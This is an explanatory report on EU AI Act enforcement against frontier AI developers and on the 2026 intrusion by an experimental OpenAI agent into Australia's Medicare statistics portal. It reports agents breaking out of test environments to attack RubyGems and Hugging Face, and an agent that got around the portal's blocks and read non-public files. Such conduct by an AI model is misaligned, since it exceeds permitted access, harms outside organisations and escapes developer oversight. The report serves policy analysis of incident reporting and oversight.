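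Commercial language models are easier to classify. If an army builds planning software on one, the Commission still supervises the model's developer because the developer also sells the model to civilians. The AI Office can test how well the model writes attack code, but it cannot examine the army's software or check how often officers accept bad advice from that software.

### What the AI Office can demand

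The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. A developer can work out in advance whether its model will cross this threshold, which it cannot do with the NSA's because that one is secret. But the EU's threshold is based on the amount of computing used in training rather than on hacking ability, as the NSA's is.

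Developers of these models must address several large-scale risks, including "cyber offence", according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Its signatories promise to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). The rules therefore allow a model to be very good at hacking if its developer manages the risk.

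Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The act's legal duties apply to all six companies, regardless of what they signed.

The code did not specify how to test models. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that developers still partly define what counts as safe and decide when to stop testing. Two companies could both report an acceptable risk of cyberattacks after very different tests. Martino Lena wants a public classification of these choices, so that outsiders can compare them without the EU prescribing one method.

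The AI Office normally starts by asking for information. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. It can also interview company staff and ask a developer to restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. A developer also risks a fine if it refuses access for an evaluation. Neither CAISI nor AISI can impose such a fine.

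### The first requests and the summer's incidents

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mondaq gives the date as the 29th, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives it as the 24th. One set of requests asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they protect those models, let outsiders test them and monitor them after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

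Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, says the first ones were titled "Simple request for information". For some other AI products, companies may ignore a "simple" request but risk a fine if they answer it falsely. It is therefore unclear how much legal force the first requests had.

After AI agents broke out of tests and attacked outside organisations, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their best-known incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software.

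Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in November that the European Commission had learned of some AI incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said her staff had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November, though Bloomberg reports that the Commission approached them in October. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which of them affected Europe and how the companies had changed their practices. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it also asked whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

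In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Any case will have to settle whether the act covers models still in testing. Four members of the European Parliament say it does not. The Commission says it can intervene from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The Commission's reading makes more sense for safety, because an unreleased model can do a hospital the same harm as one on sale. But the act is a product law built around placing things on the market, so the companies have a serious argument against that reading.

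Timing could also complicate a fine. The duties already applied when the RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents happened, but the Commission only gained the power to enforce them later, on 2 August 2026.

### Staff, contractors and computers

The AI Office has about 125 staff, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express. If AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) was right that 38 people were about to join in the Commission's July expansion, the total includes people from that group. It is unclear from the total how many staff can run a hacking test, because the office also enforces rules on copyright and training data. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the act, says the office does not have nearly enough staff.

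A panel of 60 independent scientists and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, support the office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Contractors will do much of the cyber work. The consulting firms Capgemini and Wavestone and France's national testing laboratory, LNE, will model the risks, build evaluation tools and test AI models on demand.

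Contractors can start sooner than newly hired officials, but a consulting firm may also work for the companies whose models it tests. The Commission is aware that evaluators' independence is a problem. Its AI Office held a workshop on the subject, described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Publishing the contractors' links to developers would be an easy safeguard.

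According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building its own secure test environments but gave no details when asked in September. Its science service, the Joint Research Centre, already runs Chinese, American and European models on its own secure computers. Safety and security are not the main focus of that work, adds Stanciuc (2026) in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*.

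The centre and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, are also building a platform with mock networks, due by the end of 2026, where energy companies, banks and hospitals will try out AI tools. Similar networks could serve as cyber ranges for testing dangerous models, but the tests would need realistic attacks. The EU has no signals-intelligence agency like the NSA or GCHQ, so it depends on its member states for secret knowledge of how attackers work.

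### Waiting for Mythos

European officials had to negotiate for access to the models that worried them most. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 40 partner organisations access to its Mythos model. Britain's AISI, which relies on voluntary agreements, also received access, but the EU did not, according to Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“*.

In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new model without being asked, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no concrete talks on access, tportal's *Bruxelles pregovara s OpenAI-jem i Anthropicom o pristupu AI modelima* reported. Anthropic told the Commission it needed the US government's permission to share Mythos, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*.

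Around the start of June, Anthropic made ENISA a formal offer, but the two sides still had to settle the terms, including how much access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through Mythos. A developer that runs the model on its own servers may see the code testers submit and the flaws the model finds.

The United States restricted Anthropic's newest models to its own citizens. ENISA received Mythos 5 only in September, three months after selected partners, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). It already had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The export controls explain only part of the delay, because Washington lifted them on 30 June and ENISA waited about ten more weeks.

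AISI estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by about 56 per cent in three months, so a tester who is always three months late will keep warning hospitals about abilities that attackers may already have.

ENISA can use Mythos to find flaws in European software, but unlike the AI Office, it cannot fine Anthropic or order a recall. The AI Office could now demand access for its own evaluation, but Anthropic might reply that a model available only to selected partners has not been placed on the EU market. If the United States restored its export controls, it could also bar Anthropic from sharing a model that the EU had ordered it to share. An EU official told AFP that the problem could happen again.

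Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading AI developers. That would give officials earlier access, but most of these companies are American, so the US government could still object. The same official admitted that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against US companies because Europe depends on their technology.

### Who assesses military AI instead

Each country's defence ministry has the main responsibility for testing its military AI. The European Defence Agency helps EU countries with joint research and purchases, but it cannot inspect or ban a country's weapons. NATO checks the systems it buys for its own commands. It announced full operational capability for one of them, Maven, without publishing any error rates.

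Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The protocol does not require the state to publish the result. The duty may not cover software that only recommends targets, since such software is arguably not a weapon.

A citizen of an EU country can therefore learn more about the risks of a commercial chatbot than about those of the software their country's army uses. Defence ministries may test that software well, but the AI Act gives nobody outside them the right to check whether they do.

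### Whether the exemption should stay

The main legal argument for the exemption is that the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, the act's preamble adds that defence policy is subject to international law, which it calls the more appropriate framework. A product-safety law is also an odd fit for weapons, because it is meant to stop products from hurting people and weapons are designed to hurt their intended targets.

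Secrecy is another reason for the exemption. If an army had to tell the AI Office that its classifier misses tanks under snow, the Commission's staff and contractors would hold information that an enemy could exploit. Armies at war may also need to retrain software overnight, as engineers did in Ukraine, and could not wait for the AI Office.

These are good reasons not to let the AI Office inspect armed forces, but they do not justify leaving military AI unchecked. Each country's own security-cleared inspectors could keep the same secrets. The treaties also allow the EU some role in the defence market, since it already regulates how governments buy military equipment and the export of goods with both civilian and military uses.

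The case against the exemption is strongest for national security, because intelligence services use AI on people at home as well as on foreign armies. The act will protect a traveller whom a police program wrongly matches to a watch list, but not one whom an intelligence service wrongly matches with the same program, although the consequences of the service's error may be worse. Other laws still limit what the service can do, as *The AI Act National Security Exception* notes, but they may not require anyone to measure the program's error rate.

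The EU could narrow the exemption without inspecting military sites by applying the act's accuracy rules to companies that sell slightly modified civilian software to security services. National authorities would still oversee how the software is used. Governments would object that this reveals what they buy, so the companies could give their test results to a national body with security clearance instead of the Commission.

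Member states could also act on their own. Britain's defence ministry wrote rules covering decision-support software without any EU law requiring it. An EU country could write similar rules, have an independent body check the evidence, and publish how many systems that body examined and how many it rejected.

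## The Medicare portal intrusion in Australia

In September 2026, Australia's government learned from an email OpenAI sent to a public inbox that an experimental OpenAI agent had got into a Services Australia website. Services Australia runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The intrusion had happened almost three months before the email. The harm seems to have been small, but Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI held much of the evidence.

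### Ninety-eight days

OpenAI had asked the agent to research how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the model was for internal training and evaluation and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Medicare's statistics portal, which researchers use for aggregate figures, blocked some of the agent's requests. The agent got around the blocks and "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese put it in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

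On 23 November, at a senator's request, the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Most of the dates below come from the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The intrusion happened on 18 June US time, early on 19 June in Canberra.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
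| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the incident internally by this date | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the national cyber security centre | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute know | 93 |
| 24 September | Albanese discloses the intrusion | 98 |

More than half of this time passed before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done. The company then took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its email sat unread for almost 36 hours. The responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, admitted that Services Australia checked the inbox, which often received hoaxes, only once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's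 *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke has said attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected flaw and now take about 10 hours. If he is right, a criminal who found the same flaw that morning could have used it before anyone at the agency opened OpenAI's email.

OpenAI had earlier chances to disclose the intrusion. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, meaning actions by a model that its developers or users did not intend. It included six reports, none of them about the Medicare portal. The framework puts cases that affect another organisation on a "Slow Track", although OpenAI says it will publish a first notice as soon as possible.

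### What each side could see

OpenAI wrote in its email that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. The company had found no evidence that the agent opened patient records or passwords, deleted data or kept a way to regain access. Albanese also said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

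Services Australia could check some of OpenAI's account on its own machines. It advised Albanese that the agent had written files to an internal server, which roughly matches that account. But *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reported that the agency had missed the intrusion when it happened, and that Albanese said the investigation would look into why. The blocks show that the portal responded to the agent, yet nobody seems to have acted on them. It is unclear whether the portal's logs recorded the visit and nobody read them, or whether they contained too little to reveal it. More staff could fix the first problem, but the second would require better logging.

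In 2024, the Australian National Audit Office had already rated the agency's procedures for investigating and responding to cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to IDM's *ANAO Report finds Cybersecurity shortcomings*. Before the disclosure, the Department of Home Affairs had also told agencies to fix basic security and said they did not need the most advanced AI models to protect themselves, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The incident mostly supports that advice, since the portal was an outdated system. Gallagher has since asked for the portal's data to move to the government's newer open-data site.

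The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, helped with the forensic investigation. ASD could examine the government's servers, but it could not learn from them what task an agent had or which other sites it tried. OpenAI had that information in its record of the run. The company was searching about 50 petabytes of such records for other incidents, using around 7,000 dedicated processors at a cost of more than A$717,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

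Australia's AI Safety Institute could do little to check that search. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports that the institute started with A$30 million, enough to run OpenAI's search for about six weeks, and had an advisory role without statutory powers. It could not have demanded the unreleased model for testing. A test that checked only the agent's spending figure might also have missed the problem. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney calls for evaluations that examine how an agent reaches its goal.

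Early official statements were incomplete. In September, Marles said the agent's contact with three other Australian sites appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. According to the later timeline, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of those sites, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. By October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government sites. Marles was probably passing on the best information he had.

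OpenAI itself found the intrusion partly by luck. It was reviewing old training incidents because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. The review goes back only to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, so it will not find earlier incidents.

### Rules for an act that nobody ordered

Australian law does not seem to have required OpenAI to report the intrusion. Companies still decide whether to disclose such incidents, according to *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* in the Czech magazine Computertrends. Australia does require organisations to report serious breaches of personal information they hold. If the agent had opened patient records, that duty would therefore have fallen on Services Australia, even though it did not know about the breach.

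Criminal law also fits the case poorly. The main federal offence of unauthorised access applies only to a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. OpenAI's staff ordered some research, but nobody seems to have ordered a break-in. Burke wants to rule out the defence that someone did not know "the computer was loaded".

Nobody has established whether the agent broke any current law. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* therefore overstated what was known when it reported in November that the agent had not broken any current law.

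In October 2026, US agencies asked developers to report such events voluntarily. Australia plans to go further, based on a rapid review by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). PM&C's *Terms of Reference* instructed the reviewers to consider who should report what, to whom and above what threshold. The department worked with ASD and Services Australia, so the government was partly reviewing itself. Head Topics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* reports that the review still criticised Services Australia, whose security fell short of current best practice.

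On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations. One is to consider making companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving AI agents within a fixed time. Another is for officials to examine a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to stop a model causing harm. The government is also considering duties to allow independent assessments of models and to publish safety frameworks, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a Guardian report. Albanese promised a new regulator that could evaluate models itself and impose penalties. But EconoTimes points out that the review itself creates no reporting duty and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

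A deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If the law had given OpenAI three days from 12 August to report the intrusion, Services Australia would have received the email on 15 August, 26 days sooner but still 58 days after the intrusion. To shorten the first 55 days, developers would have to monitor their agents. A duty that begins when a company learns of an incident also gives it a reason not to look for incidents. The proposed offence might counter this, because a developer that had not monitored its agents would struggle to show that it took reasonable steps. The government also expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties.

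Faster reporting is possible. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, OpenAI says it now monitors its models in real time during training, which allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

Lawmakers would also have to decide which incidents require a report. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If only one in a million contained a trivial misaligned action and each had to be reported, every billion runs would produce 1,000 reports, and officials who check an inbox once a day could easily miss the serious ones. A better rule would require a report whenever an agent enters someone else's system without permission, even if it takes nothing of value. The rule should also cover government testers, since agents in a British AISI evaluation also acted against outsiders in July.

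Some experts prefer to rely on existing law. Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor at Macquarie University, praised Australia's earlier national AI plan, which dropped proposed compulsory rules for high-risk AI and instead looked for gaps in current legislation. The Medicare case revealed one such gap, so a narrow reporting duty would fit her approach. Another objection is that criminal penalties could discourage AI companies from building the data centres the government wants. That may be a reason to draft the new offence carefully, but it hardly applies to compulsory reporting, which OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome.

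### The Hugging Face records

The public learned more about the July attack on Hugging Face than about the Medicare intrusion. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were responsible. Outside investigators from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, later reviewed OpenAI's records and published their findings. Readers could therefore compare accounts from the victim, the developer and outside experts. Public information about the Medicare intrusion has come mainly from statements by the Australian government and OpenAI, both of which had reasons to play it down.

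Even an outside review depends on what the developer lets people see. In a letter of 9 September, US Senator Josh Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" about the Hugging Face attack, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. He sent the company 16 questions and demanded its internal records. Some redactions are reasonable, but a developer that chooses them can also remove what embarrasses it. Investigators who work by invitation have much the same problem as auditors hired by the company they audit.

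Australia's proposed regulator could avoid this if it had the right to demand the complete record of a run. ASD could then compare that record with the traces on the government's servers. Actions found only on the servers would suggest that OpenAI had left something out of its record, while actions found only in OpenAI's record would suggest a gap in the agency's monitoring.

### What the hearing achieved

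On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised in Sydney to a parliamentary committee on AI. Neither Sam Altman nor Anthropic's Dario Amodei attended, although Anthropic had asked for another date, according to *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026).

Kwon's answers contained information that testing a model could not have revealed. He explained that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and so wrote to their technical counterparts instead of ministers. He accepted that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. He also promised that the company would in future notify those affected even before it fully understood an incident. Testing agencies mostly depend on developers' goodwill for access, so they have less freedom than a committee to press executives on such points in public.

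The committee had no way to check what the companies told it, however. Kwon said that OpenAI had found no further cases involving Australian websites. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts without finding anything similar. Both statements may be true, but their value depends on how well the searches could detect intrusions. A testing agency with access to the records could measure that by hiding 100 made-up intrusions among them and counting how many each company's search found.

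Parliament got details from its own government that had not come from Kwon's testimony. The tabled messages showed that news of the breach took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, and that government staff worried OpenAI might announce it before they were ready.

Less is known about the private conversations. Albanese spoke to Altman in New York about the breach and later said Altman had acknowledged that OpenAI's protocols "were not up to scratch here". Marles met Altman in early September to discuss working together on advanced AI models. The committee could not ask Altman whether he knew by then that one of those models had broken into a Medicare website.
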